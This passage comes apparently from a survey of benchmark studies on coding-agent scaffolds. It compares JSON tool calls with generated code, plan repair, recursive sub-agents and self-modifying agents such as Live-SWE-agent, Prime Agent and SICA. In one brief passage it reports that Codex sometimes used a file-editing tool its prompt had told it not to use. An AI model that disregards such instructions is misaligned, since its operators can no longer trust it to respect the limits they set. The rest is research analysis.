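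In another test, JSON was still more accurate than code, by 81.3% to 78.1%, after the prompt was padded with irrelevant functions until it described 128 of them. Average accuracy fell by 2.3 points with JSON and rose by 5.5 points with code. Patel and colleagues count this as a sign of robustness, but code had started well behind on these 31 items.

### Where the token savings come from

Much of the interest in generated code since 2025 has come from companies that wanted to save tokens when agents use MCP. In September 2025, *Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, two engineers at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, proposed turning an MCP server's tools into a TypeScript programming interface. The model gets a single tool that runs code in a sandbox without internet access, and it sees only what the program prints. Varda and Pai called the results striking but published no measurements.

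In November 2025, Anthropic gave the example of a user who asks an agent to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into Salesforce, a customer database. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, once as the result of the first call and once as an argument of the second. For a two-hour meeting, that could add 50,000 tokens. Anthropic also calculated that an agent that opens only the tool definitions it needs would use 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000, a reduction of 98.7%. These figures come from a vendor's worked example, which included no benchmark or success rate.

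In *Code Mode*, which Cloudflare published in February 2026, Carey reported that describing each of the more than 2,500 operations in Cloudflare's programming interface as a separate tool would take 1.17 million tokens. Cloudflare instead offers two tools, one that searches the documentation with code and one that executes code, and their descriptions take about 1,000 tokens. This too is a vendor's example, and it counts only the tokens in the tool descriptions, not those the agent uses while working.

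Neither figure isolates the effect of generated code. A scaffold can load fewer tool definitions without generated code, for instance by letting the agent search for relevant tools and then call them in JSON. Carey mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this. A fair test has to separate how an agent finds its tools from how it calls them.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, compared tool calls with generated code in a pre-registered study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before running the final tests. In those tests, three open-weight models attempted 119 tasks using 42 simulated tools for jobs such as billing, searching logs and managing calendars. A program checked whether the simulated systems were in the right state after each task.

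Rai set up the tools in four ways. In plain MCP, the prompt includes every tool definition and every result. In code mode, the model searches for tools and writes scripts, and only a script's final output returns to the prompt. The other two add a router, a small separate model that picks a few tools before the agent starts. The table gives the success rate and the average number of tokens per task.

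| Model | Plain MCP | Router, JSON calls | Code mode | Router, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7%; 26,602 | 82.4%; 15,099 | 99.2%; 4,362 | 98.3%; 5,703 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6%; 16,779 | 86.6%; 10,439 | 89.1%; 5,112 | 93.3%; 3,921 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1%; 74,608 | 56.3%; 35,547 | 55.5%; 7,553 | 67.2%; 9,867 |

Code mode used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than plain MCP, but it changed both how the agents found tools and how they called them. The two versions with a router are easier to compare, because the same router chose the tools in both. Code still used 62% fewer tokens for Qwen and Gemma and 72% fewer for Nemotron. The router alone, with JSON calls, saved 38% to 52%. So a better way of finding tools accounts for part of the saving, and calling them from a program accounts for another large part. The comparison is imperfect because the code version could fall back on JSON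 calls, as it did in 13.4% of Nemotron's runs.

Rai's main measure combined success with cost:

U = success − 0.01 × (tokens / 1,000) − 0.002 × seconds

With these weights, 10,000 extra tokens cancel out ten points of success. Code mode scored significantly higher than plain MCP for Qwen and Nemotron but not for Gemma. The advantage for Qwen and Nemotron held under all five sets of weights that Rai tried. Nemotron's gain in U was 0.86. Higher success contributed 0.19 of that, and lower token use contributed nearly all the rest.

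The evidence from the router versions is weaker. Code beat JSON calls for all three models when Rai treated the 119 tasks as independent, but the tasks came from only 21 templates. When Rai accounted for this, only Qwen's result remained significant. The tests also did not confirm Rai's expectation that a router would improve code mode.

Rai gave Qwen ten tasks and added real but unrelated tool definitions. With 42 tools, code mode used 74% fewer tokens than plain MCP. With 200 tools it used 95% fewer, as plain MCP needed about 148,000 tokens per task. With 2,000 tools the definitions no longer fitted into the context window, so plain MCP failed every task, while code mode solved nine of the ten. Savings like the 98.7% in Anthropic's example are therefore plausible for an agent with a very large set of tools, but an agent with a dozen tools has far fewer tokens to save.

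Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, found savings with real MCP servers as well. They ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 34 tasks with ten servers, which covered areas such as weather data, unit conversion and Wikipedia. Code used fewer tokens, less time and fewer turns with every model. Most tasks took a single turn with code, while tasks done with ordinary tool calls often took dozens. The token savings were largest on tasks that involved two or three servers. However, code had more unusually slow runs, mostly because the agent spent a long time searching for tools. It also created new ways to attack the agent.

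### Writing the program before seeing the results

An agent that makes one tool call at a time sees each result before it decides what to do next. If it writes a program instead, it has to specify how to handle results it has not yet seen. Patel and colleagues' experiments do not test this difference, because their functions are stubs that return the arguments they receive.

One of their items asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, and then for the perimeter of a square whose side is that circumference. With working tools, a script could pass the first result to the second function:

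```python
c = circumference(radius=7)
p = square_perimeter(side=c)
```

With stubs, `c` contains the radius and not the circumference. The model therefore has to work out the intermediate value itself, and in simplified form its script looked like this:

```python
c = circumference(radius=7)
p = square_perimeter(side=2 * math.pi * 7)
```

The scorer counts this as correct because the script makes both expected calls with the right arguments. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether models fill in arguments correctly, and that the results may not carry over to tools whose output affects later calls. Most of a coding agent's tools are like this. In the migration example, no model could predict which 40 lines `find_callers` will return.

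The limitation matters most for their test of chained calls, in which each call depends on the one before. In chains of 12 or more calls, code scored 18.8 points higher than JSON. Across chains of all lengths, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 80.8% with JSON to 96.2% with code. Python did the arithmetic in these scripts, which may explain part of the gain. Patel and colleagues write that every Anthropic model held up in all their additional tests, but their figures show that Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% with JSON to 73.1% with code on chains.

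Rai's simulated tools do return data, and what the model knew about that data beforehand was very important. Rai wrote a short description of each tool's return value, with details such as whether it was a list and which fields it contained. Without these descriptions, the model knew only that a tool returned either a list or a dictionary.

| Model | Plain MCP | Code mode with descriptions | Code mode without them |
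|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Without the descriptions, Gemma scored 22.7 points lower and Nemotron 39.5 points lower, while Qwen's small loss was not significant. Gemma and Nemotron, the weaker models, then scored about 20 points lower with code than with plain MCP. An experimenter who had left out the descriptions would have concluded that code was the wrong choice for these two models.

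The migration script shows why this happens. It reads `c.file` and `c.line` from each result of `find_callers`. A model that knows only that the function returns a list might write `c["path"]` instead, and the script would crash. With separate tool calls, the model would have seen the field names in the first result. An agent that writes code can print one result before writing the main script, but this takes another turn, and Rai allowed only three scripts per task.

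This test was not among Rai's 12 pre-registered comparisons. Rai planned it after analysing the main results but before running it, and earlier trials on development tasks had produced similar drops. Rai also wrote the descriptions by hand and refined them on those tasks, so automatically generated ones might help less. Descriptions may also be missing altogether. Varda and Pai's example of converting an MCP server into TypeScript gives each tool's inputs a proper type but declares its output fields as `any`, so the model has to guess what they contain.

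Good descriptions do not help when the right next step depends on what a result means. Felendler and colleagues had three copies of GPT-4o judge the quality of the answers, and code and tool calls scored about the same on most tasks. Code scored lower on some of the tasks with three servers, typically because the program lacked a branch for a case that came up. An agent making separate calls could notice the problem and try something else. Separate calls also sometimes did better on open-ended work with Wikipedia and Reddit, where the agent had to read a text to judge its relevance. Code suited calculations, unit conversions and jobs in which one result leads to many independent calls.

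### Coding agents that already have a shell

Most of these experiments compare code with tool calls that cannot run programs. A coding agent usually has a shell already, so a special tool for running code may add little. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested this with Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. They gave each agent three sets of tools:

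- the agent's normal tools, including a shell and tools for editing files
- a shell and some read-only tools for browsing files
- a single tool called `execute_code`, which runs Python or shell code in a session that stays open between calls

The agents worked on 93 computation tasks that Yang and colleagues had put together, in areas such as data processing and machine learning, and on 100 issues from SWE-bench. Each agent attempted every task three times with each set of tools. Yang and colleagues deleted each project's history, where an agent might have found the real fix, and added the hidden tests only after the agent had finished.

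The table compares `execute_code` with whichever of the other two sets was cheaper.

| Tasks | Agent | Difference in pass rate | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the differences in pass rate is statistically significant. Claude Code had the same outcome in all nine attempts on 74% of the SWE-bench issues, and Codex did on 79%, regardless of which tools they used. A sample of 100 issues could still be too small to detect a difference of a few points, and half of the issues come from SWE-bench Verified, which has faulty tests.

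In this experiment, Claude Code and Codex solved about as many tasks without their file-editing tools as with them. In 2024, by contrast, SWE-agent's specialised commands had added seven points over a plain shell. Mini-SWE-agent's developers think strong models no longer need special tools, and this experiment is better evidence for that view than mini-SWE-agent's own score.

Claude Code's cost saving on computation tasks came from input tokens, which fell by 33.6% while output tokens hardly changed. A model that does its work in fewer, larger scripts reprocesses its history less often. Costs fell on 85 of the 93 tasks, but the median saving was only about two cents.

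On SWE-bench, Codex made almost the same number of model queries per run with its normal tools (18.2) as with `execute_code` (18.0). With `execute_code` it made fewer tool calls, 17.1 instead of 22.9, because one script could do the work of several shell commands. Its scripts also kept very long outputs out of the prompt. The longest 1% of outputs reached the shell tool's limit of about 40,000 characters with the normal tools, but began at about 17,000 with `execute_code`. On one Django issue, a broad keyword search with the normal tools matched a lot of unrelated data and hit the limit, while a narrower search with `execute_code` returned 1,514 characters. Overall, `execute_code` reduced input tokens by 24.8%. Removing tools did not have this effect by itself, since Codex with only a shell cost 4.8% more than with its normal tools.

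Claude Code produced 39.9% more output tokens on SWE-bench with `execute_code`, which required it to write a small Python program for every change. Its normal editing tool takes the old text and the new text. The increase was larger on issues that required more editing. Failed runs accounted for much of the additional cost. On the 49 issues that Claude Code usually solved with every set of tools, the cost difference shrank from 14.4% to 4.1%, although output tokens were still 44.2% higher. The increase in output is well established, but the increase in cost could be due to chance.

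The method has two weaknesses. First, Codex has no setting that disables its file-editing tool, so Yang and colleagues used the prompt to tell the model not to use it. The model still used it occasionally, making 4 recorded edits in the `execute_code` runs they checked, compared with 344 in the normal version. Second, they had to adjust the costs because providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and customers can't turn this discount off. Ignoring the discount gives similar savings in the two significant cases, 24.4% and 17.8%.

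### Why the results differ

Rai found that code raised Nemotron's success by 19 points, while Yang and colleagues found no measurable change in either of their agents. Much of this difference probably comes from what code replaced. In Rai's plain MCP condition, the model had to read every result and copy the relevant parts into the next call. Yang and colleagues' agents, Claude Code and Codex, could already search, filter and edit many files with one shell command. A code tool can improve little except cost when an agent already has a shell.

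The better approach also depends on the kind of work. A program works well when the agent must repeat a known operation or reduce a large result to a few lines, as in the 40 replacements of the migration example. Separate steps suit work in which each result changes the plan, such as tracing an unfamiliar bug. One issue can require both kinds of work, which is a reason to give an agent both options. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend keeping Claude Code's normal editing tools for changes to a codebase, at least where many attempts fail, and using only `execute_code` for computation.

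Stronger models generally gain more from code, or at least lose less. Qwen did almost as well without descriptions of return values, and in the CodeAct experiments mostly the better models benefited. Patel and colleagues see a divide between model generations in their results, but release dates predict those results only roughly. GPT-5.4-mini failed even though it came out seven months after GPT-5-nano, which did not. The GPT-5.6 models' large gains are also partly due to their weak JSON scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.8% with code, barely more than GPT-4o's 81.9% with JSON.

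Even the failures that Patel and colleagues attribute to the models may be due more to the interface. The model had to write its script inside a shell command inside a JSON request, which makes mistakes with line breaks more likely. The scaffold also stopped after one attempt, so the model never received Python's error message. Felendler and colleagues let agents revise a failed program, and in their tests GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 completed most tasks about as well with code as with tool calls. The tasks were different, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a second attempt would have fixed many of the failed scripts.

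Each experiment therefore compares two particular interfaces as well as the general approaches of tool calling and code generation. A developer choosing between the approaches would learn more from a trial with their own model and tools than from the average over 14 models. The trial should include usable descriptions of return values and a chance to correct errors, since leaving out either can reverse the result.

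None of these experiments tests self-modification. The models wrote programs for the task at hand, and people fixed the tools and the scaffold beforehand. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a function the model defined in one call was still available in the next, but every run started with a fresh configuration. No agent could keep a tool for a later task, so a gain from generated code in these studies is not evidence that agents can improve their own scaffolds.

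## Benchmark tests of agents that revise plans and tools during a task

An agent can change its plan or tools during a task, even if it starts the next task from scratch. Researchers have tried this with plans written as programs, programs that start other models or agents, and tools that an agent writes while fixing a bug. They tested the plans mostly in text games, which make it easy to see how revision works but provide little evidence of how much it would help with software. They tested the agents that write their own tools on real bug reports.

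### Repairing a plan when a check fails

*AdaPlanner* covers household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent types commands such as "go to countertop 2" and reads a sentence in reply. The steps of its Python plan end with an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. The plan also has an argument, `start_from`, that sets the step it starts from.

In the earlier lettuce example, the agent has to put the clean lettuce on the dining table. It searches the room until the simulation replies that countertop 2 holds a knife, a lettuce, a saltshaker and a soap bottle. Because the exact wording of this reply was not known in advance, the plan calls `ask_LLM()`, which has the model pick out the name `lettuce 1`. The agent takes the lettuce and tries to clean it there, but the simulation allows cleaning only at a sink, so the next assertion fails.

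The scaffold queries the model again, with a report of where the agent is, what it is holding and its last three exchanges with the simulation. The model adds the trip to the sink and chooses to resume at step 3. Because the scaffold saved all the variables, the agent does not have to search for the lettuce again.

With GPT-3, AdaPlanner completed 91.8% of 134 tasks. Reflexion, which retries a task after writing notes on its failure, completed 88.1% using GPT-3 together with a GPT-3.5 model. ReAct, which reasons briefly and then chooses a single action, completed 61.9% with GPT-3. AdaPlanner's lead was much larger with a cheaper GPT-3.5 model, at 80.6% against 53.0% for Reflexion and 47.8% for ReAct. On tasks that involve two objects, however, AdaPlanner with GPT-3 completed only 47%, while Reflexion completed 94%.

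Another test replaced the code with plans in ordinary English. Success fell from 81% to 46% in ALFWorld, and from 93% to 66% on a set of small web tasks. English plans have no assertions to stop them when a check fails, so the drop may reflect the loss of those checks as well as the change in notation. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and later ones probably follow English plans more reliably.

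AdaPlanner can also save a successful plan as a prompt example for later tasks, but it does so only if including the example raises the success rate. This small acceptance gate is needed because a repaired plan may contain details of one particular room, much as the saved `migrate` tool contained the argument name `sql`. When the model had only one human-written example, for the simplest type of task, these saved examples nearly doubled its success rate on the other five types.

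### Expanding a plan as execution reaches it

AdaPlanner's model has to write every step before the agent has seen anything. *ReCode* postpones the details. In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to put two alarm clocks in a dresser and can carry only one at a time. The model's first expansion of the task looks like this in simplified form:

```python
obj, target, places = declare_init_vars(instruction, observation)
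clock = find_and_take(obj, places)
put_in(clock, target)
places = update_places(places, target)
clock = find_and_take_again(obj, places)
put_in_again(clock, target)
```

All six functions are placeholders. The runtime starts at the top, and the model fills in `declare_init_vars`, which sets the object to `alarmclock`, the target to `dresser 1` and the places to a list of 11 locations. The runtime then reaches `find_and_take` and queries the model again. The prompt contains this function call and the current variables but no history of earlier steps. The model writes a loop:

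```python
for place in places:
    seen = run(f"go to {place}")
    if "closed" in seen:
        seen = run(f"open {place}")
    if obj in seen:
        clock = first_match(obj, seen)
        run(f"take {clock} from {place}")
        break
```

The simulation can carry out every `run` command as a primitive action, so this branch needs no further expansion. The agent finds two clocks on the desk and takes one. After it puts the clock in the dresser, the next function shortens the list so that the second search begins at the desk. The task takes seven expansions, including the first.

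The table gives average scores over ALFWorld, WebShop (an online shop) and ScienceWorld (a simulated laboratory). ALFWorld and ScienceWorld each count twice because they have separate sets of familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (one action at a time) | 47.4% | 52.2% | 66.4% |
| CodeAct (code actions) | 43.9% | 40.9% | 42.3% |
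| AdaPlanner (full plan, then repairs) | 50.3% | 47.2% | 54.2% |
| ReCode (expansion on demand) | 60.8% | 66.2% | 69.2% |

ReCode's lead over the best alternative is 10.5 points with GPT-4o mini and 14 with Gemini, but less than 3 with DeepSeek, the strongest of the three. In ScienceWorld, DeepSeek scored 68.5% on familiar tasks and 61.8% on unfamiliar ones with ReAct, but only 50.2% on both with ReCode. The result of a laboratory experiment often determines what to do next, which suits an agent that acts one step at a time. ReCode's model also loses access to any information it has not saved in a variable.

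The clearest evidence for filling in functions during a task comes from two simulated robot tasks that compare ReCode with Code-as-Policies, an earlier method. Both have the model write a program with missing functions, but Code-as-Policies fills them all in before the robot moves. With GPT-4o mini, Code-as-Policies picked up a cube in 34% of 50 attempts and ReCode in 78%. On a pulling task with Gemini, Code-as-Policies succeeded in 44% of attempts and ReCode in all 50.

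In ScienceWorld, GPT-4o mini's score peaked when the scaffold allowed eight levels of functions and declined with deeper nesting. The average depth was about two levels in ALFWorld and between five and six in ScienceWorld. With GPT-4o mini, ReCode cost an average of 0.19 cents per task, compared with 0.90 cents for ReAct and 1.22 cents for CodeAct.

Some of the structure in these generated plans came from examples that people wrote. ReCode's prompt includes a worked example about cooling a mug, and the search loop in the alarm-clock run matches a function in that example almost line for line. The other methods received the same number of examples, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But it doesn't show how well the model would divide up a task for which nobody had written an example, such as fixing an unfamiliar bug.

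### Programs that call models or whole agents

A program can also call a language model on part of the work. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early version, in which a Python session can start another session for a subtask. The new session shares no variables with the old one, but receives arguments and returns an answer, like a function.

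Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, use such calls to handle inputs that are too long for the context window. The scaffold stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session and tells the model only how long it is, how it begins and how to access the rest. The model then writes code that examines the input and calls other models on pieces of it. If the migration of the 40 callers produced an enormous test log, for example, the model might write this:

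```python
notes = []
for part in chunks(log, 2000):
    notes.append(ask_model("List failures involving iter_rows:\n" + part))
Final = ask_model("Group these by cause:\n" + "\n".join(notes))
```

The scaffold shows the model only a short piece of what the program prints, so long results have to stay in variables. Once the program sets `Final`, the scaffold returns its value as the answer. The loop can make thousands of calls without the model writing out each one.

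Zhang and colleagues compared this design with other scaffolds on long inputs. The table shows their results with GPT-5, which used the smaller GPT-5-mini for sub-calls in the recursive versions. The codebase questions are multiple-choice. The labelling tasks require a judgement about nearly every entry in a dataset, and the pairs tasks require considering nearly every pair of entries.

| Scaffold | Codebase questions | Labelling | Pairs |
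|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive design without sub-calls | 58.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive design, one level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive design, three levels | 58.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For codebase questions, the large improvement comes from keeping the input outside the prompt. An ordinary coding agent already does this when it reads files from disk, and OpenCode did about as well as the recursive design. Sub-calls matter most for the pairs tasks, which require judging each entry separately, something keyword searches do poorly. However, there were only 20 pairs tasks.

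Another model, Qwen3-Coder, did worse with more recursion. It answered 66% of the codebase questions without sub-calls, 56% with one level of them and 44% with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's frequent syntax errors, which multiply when each sub-call writes its own programs. Costs vary widely between runs. The median run costs less than a single query to GPT-5 with the whole input, but a few runs go wrong and cost enough to push the average above that.

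The model also has to divide the problem well. On a benchmark of long reasoning problems, the recursive design raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and its computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. When people added hints to the prompt about how to split the problems, these scores rose to 32.0% and 46.0%, so the drop came mostly from the model's poor plans.

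Lumer and Paul (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, replace the model call with a whole agent that has its own file tools, shell and planning step. Anthropic's dynamic workflows for Claude Code work in a similar way. For more than a handful of subtasks, the parent agent writes a script that starts all the agents in parallel. On the 40 callers, the script could look like this:

```python
async def migrate(c):
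    return await Task(
        description="migrate one caller",
        prompt=f"Use iter_rows in {c.file}. Check what happens to rows.")

results = await asyncio.gather(
    *[migrate(c) for c in find_callers("get_rows")])
```

Here, an agent reads each caller and might notice, before any test fails, that `len(rows)` needs a list, whereas a plain replacement script treats every caller alike. Each agent can start other agents, up to a default limit of three levels. The agents work in separate workspaces and cannot see one another's results, so a coding task would need some way to merge their edits.

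Lumer and Paul tested the design on 199 tasks that involve answering questions about long collections of entries. It scored 81.4% with GPT-5 and 89.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The published scores for GPT-5 were 71.8% with Codex and 64.4% with the recursive design of Zhang and colleagues.

Lumer and Paul attribute the ten-point gain over Codex to the scaffold because both systems use the same model. But the Codex score comes from another research group's experiment, and the new scaffold differs from Codex in several ways. They did not compare starting agents through code with starting them through ordinary tool calls, and they did not measure the cost with GPT-5. Some of the gain may come from using many more model calls.

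GPT-5's score also fell with document length, from about 93% on documents of up to 64,000 tokens, which fit in its context window anyway, to about 66% on longer ones. Lumer and Paul describe the gains as consistent at every length, but they compare each length group's score with Codex's average over all lengths, so it is unclear how much the design helps on the longest documents.

*Spine* (2026) raises the general objection that dividing work this way adds another agent run and more communication for every extra subtask. Lumer and Paul expect caching to offset much of this overhead, because all the agents start from the same text. But caching works only if that text comes at the very beginning of each prompt. *Spine* notes that if the shared text follows instructions that differ between agents, each agent has to process it again.

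Newer systems have adopted the basic arrangement. In *Recursa* (2026), the model works in a Python session and calls tools and other agents as functions. The system learns by adding to a store of instructions and skills, while the scaffold and the models stay fixed.

### Tools written while fixing a bug

*Live-SWE-agent* (November 2025) describes an agent that can add to its tools during a task. It starts as mini-SWE-agent, with only a shell. The agent receives the codebase and the issue, and at each step it either runs a command or writes a tool, which is a script that the shell can execute. After each result, the scaffold prompts the model to reflect on its past steps and decide whether a new tool would help. The agent can also rewrite a tool that does not work. This continues until the agent submits a patch. It does not keep the tools it wrote for the next issue.

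One of the tools the agent wrote searches code. It runs with `python search_code.py 'code' src/`, skips irrelevant folders, shows the lines around each match and stops after 20 matches. SWE-agent's search command, designed by hand in 2024, has a similar limit. Another tool analyses Go source files to find definitions, references and imports. It helped the agent solve an issue that the best earlier agent had failed to solve.

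Live-SWE-agent solved 77.4% of SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* reports 74% for the same model with the plain shell, so the gain was about three points, or 17 issues. On 24 November 2025, four days after the Gemini result, the project announced 79.2% with Claude Opus 4.5. *Live-SWE-agent* describes this as very close to the score of the scaffold Anthropic's engineers built for that model.

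The tools add little to the cost. Each issue cost an average of $0.68 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, $0.27 with GPT-5 and $0.05 with GPT-5-mini. On 50 issues in other programming languages, Sonnet's success rate rose from 40% with mini-SWE-agent to 46%, and its cost per issue rose from $0.59 to $0.66. Agents that rewrite themselves between tasks needed more than 500 hours of preparation before attempting the issues.

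On the 731 public issues of SWE-bench Pro, the agent solved 45.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SWE-agent, which has nearly 7,000 lines of code and hand-built tools, solved 43.6% with the same model. The difference is too small to establish that the tools the agent made are better than the hand-built ones, but they were at least about as good.

The gain depended heavily on the model. The developers ran several models on the same 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified:

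| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 44% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 76% |

GPT-5-nano failed to identify what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Two other Claude models gained four and six points. Each issue counts for two points here, so Sonnet's 14-point gain is a net gain of seven solved issues. In a standard sign test, that gain is significant only if the new scaffold failed on at most one issue that the old one had solved.

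A further experiment on these 50 issues tested the instruction to make tools separately from the repeated request to reflect. Without either, Sonnet solved 62%. When only the initial prompt told it to make tools, it wrote 2.9 tools per issue and solved 64%. Adding the request to reflect after every step raised these figures to 3.3 tools and 76%. Most of the improvement thus came from the repeated request, although the agent wrote only slightly more tools.

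The developers think reflection leads the agent to make tools better suited to the issue, but pausing to review past steps may also help by itself. The experiment did not include a version that asks the model to reflect but not to write tools, which would distinguish the two explanations.

*AgentSPEX* (2026), an independent comparison, found no gain from making tools during a task. Wang, Huang and colleagues averaged results from Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Live-SWE-agent solved 74.6%, mini-SWE-agent 76.2%, and AgentSPEX, their own system for running workflows that people write in advance, 77.1%. They had an interest in their system coming out ahead, and the differences are small enough to be chance. But they had less reason to favour mini-SWE-agent over Live-SWE-agent, and the result is hard to reconcile with a steady benefit from making tools.

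Both sets of results could be right if weak models cannot make useful tools and the strongest models no longer need them. That would fit Yang, Yu and Desell's finding that removing the file-editing tools from Claude Code and Codex hardly changed how many issues they solved. The evidence for this pattern is thin, though, because it comes from 50 issues in one experiment and a small difference in another.

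SWE-bench Verified can no longer establish whether self-modifying scaffolds outperform fixed tool-calling. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark rose from 79.2% in December 2025 to 97% by September 2026. An agent that scores 97% fails only 15 issues. OpenAI's audit had found serious flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 issues, so the agent must have passed at least 67 flawed ones, probably partly from memory. A better scaffold could raise the score by three points at most.

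Harder benchmarks leave more room for scores to improve. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, a benchmark whose problems and tests people wrote from scratch for existing codebases. Its solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 70%. All the models used mini-SWE-agent, so running Live-SWE-agent on the same problems would allow a useful comparison of the two scaffolds.

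### Whether a throwaway script changes the agent

On one view, Live-SWE-agent is doing ordinary programming when it writes scripts, and its architecture never changes. Human programmers often write small scripts too, and nobody describes this as modifying the programmer. The agent's scripts are files that it runs through the same shell as everything else, and they disappear when the task ends. The system prompt and the loop that queries the model stay the same throughout.

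The Live-SWE-agent paper argues that an agent is itself software, so a script it can call again extends the agent. As future work, the paper suggests that the same method could rewrite the system prompt and the workflow, and that an agent could save its tools for later tasks. The published experiments cover only tools made and used within a single issue.

Their answer holds for a search tool that the agent uses repeatedly, because the tool changes how the agent does the rest of the task. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, the agent has changed one of its assets and used the change later. A script that the agent runs only once does not meet this standard. The average of 3.3 tools per issue does not show how many the agent reused.

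*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that tools written by an agent make the scaffold more adaptable, but that people still design the larger system that controls which code may run and which code the agent may keep. Live-SWE-agent fits this description. Mini-SWE-agent could already write scripts because it had a shell. Live-SWE-agent's developers added instructions to do so and a request to reflect, both of which are fixed parts of the scaffold. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a change people made to the scaffold, which led the agent to write tools.

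Some later systems do change the scaffold during a task. *Harness^2* (2026) describes an agent that generates new versions of the scaffold it is running in and refines them using evidence from execution. The part that directs these improvements changes only after the task. The objection about throwaway scripts does not apply here because the agent replaces the scaffold that runs its actions.

### Prime Agent and the contribution of the model

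Prime Agent, an open-source coding agent from Prime Intellect, combines several of these ideas. In *Prime Agent* (August 2026), Karten, Zhang and Thomas argued that designers built existing scaffolds around the abilities of older models. In their view, fixed tool formats and summaries of old context now force the model to work around its own scaffold, and prompts written in advance cannot adapt to what the agent learns.

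Prime Agent's model has one tool, a Python session that stays open. Everything else, including sub-agents, is a function in that session. Each sub-agent is another copy of Prime Agent. As in Zhang and colleagues' recursive design, the model can treat its own history as data. The scaffold summarises the conversation when it gets long but keeps the full record on disk, where a program can look up what the summary left out.

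The agent can also create, read, update and delete its prompts, skills, memory and sub-agents in response to events during a task. This goes well beyond Live-SWE-agent's scripts, because a revised prompt affects every later query that uses it. Sub-agents can persist too, so the agent can message one long after starting it.

With Claude Opus 5, Prime Agent scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, above the reported score of human experts. Karten and colleagues write that performance depends on both the model and the scaffold, and that they expect further gains as developers train models around the scaffold. The score also provides little direct evidence of how well Prime Agent fixes bugs, since the puzzles have no existing codebase or test suite.

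Results on other benchmarks suggest that the model's contribution is large. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the problems and Gemini 3 Flash solved 5% in the same plain scaffold. In Live-SWE-agent's experiments, the scaffold raised scores by 2 to 14 points for every model except GPT-5-nano, which did worse with it. The scaffold can matter much more when a task does not fit the model's usual way of working. On the pairs tasks, GPT-5's score rose from almost zero to 58 with one level of sub-calls.

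Running Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 with only a plain Python session would show how much Prime Agent's other features contribute. A second run with sub-agents but without the ability to edit prompts and skills would isolate the effect of self-modification. Repeating both runs with a weaker model would show whether that ability helps models in general or only those good enough to use it, as with Live-SWE-agent's tools.

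## Benchmark tests of agents that rewrite their scaffold between tasks

Prime Agent revises its prompts and skills while it works on a task. Other agents rewrite their own source code after finishing a batch of tasks, then run every later task on the new version. Because the old and new versions can attempt the same tasks with the same model, comparing them is a fairly direct test of whether changing the scaffold helps.

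Most agents that rewrite their scaffold between tasks follow the same loop. The agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, and the system stores a record of each run. A model studies the records for a weakness and proposes a change to the scaffold's code. The agent makes the change, and the system tests the new version and uses a rule to decide whether to keep it. In the migration example, the agent might fix the saved `migrate` tool so that it no longer assumes every argument is called `sql`.

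Two earlier systems had parts of this loop. In the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP; Zelikman et al., 2023), a program that improves code works on its own code. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, point out that STOP handled only algorithmic puzzles and could not work on an ordinary software project. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu and colleagues had one agent design another. The designer rewrites a single function of the new agent and never changes itself, so improvements to the new agent do not improve the designer.

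### SICA

Robeyns and colleagues removed the separate designer. In their system, SICA (April 2025), the best version so far looks through the results of all earlier versions, chooses an improvement and makes it in its own code. "Best" refers to a utility that rewards speed and low cost as well as solved tasks:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 s)

Cost and time count only up to $10 and 300 seconds per task, and running out of time halves the result.

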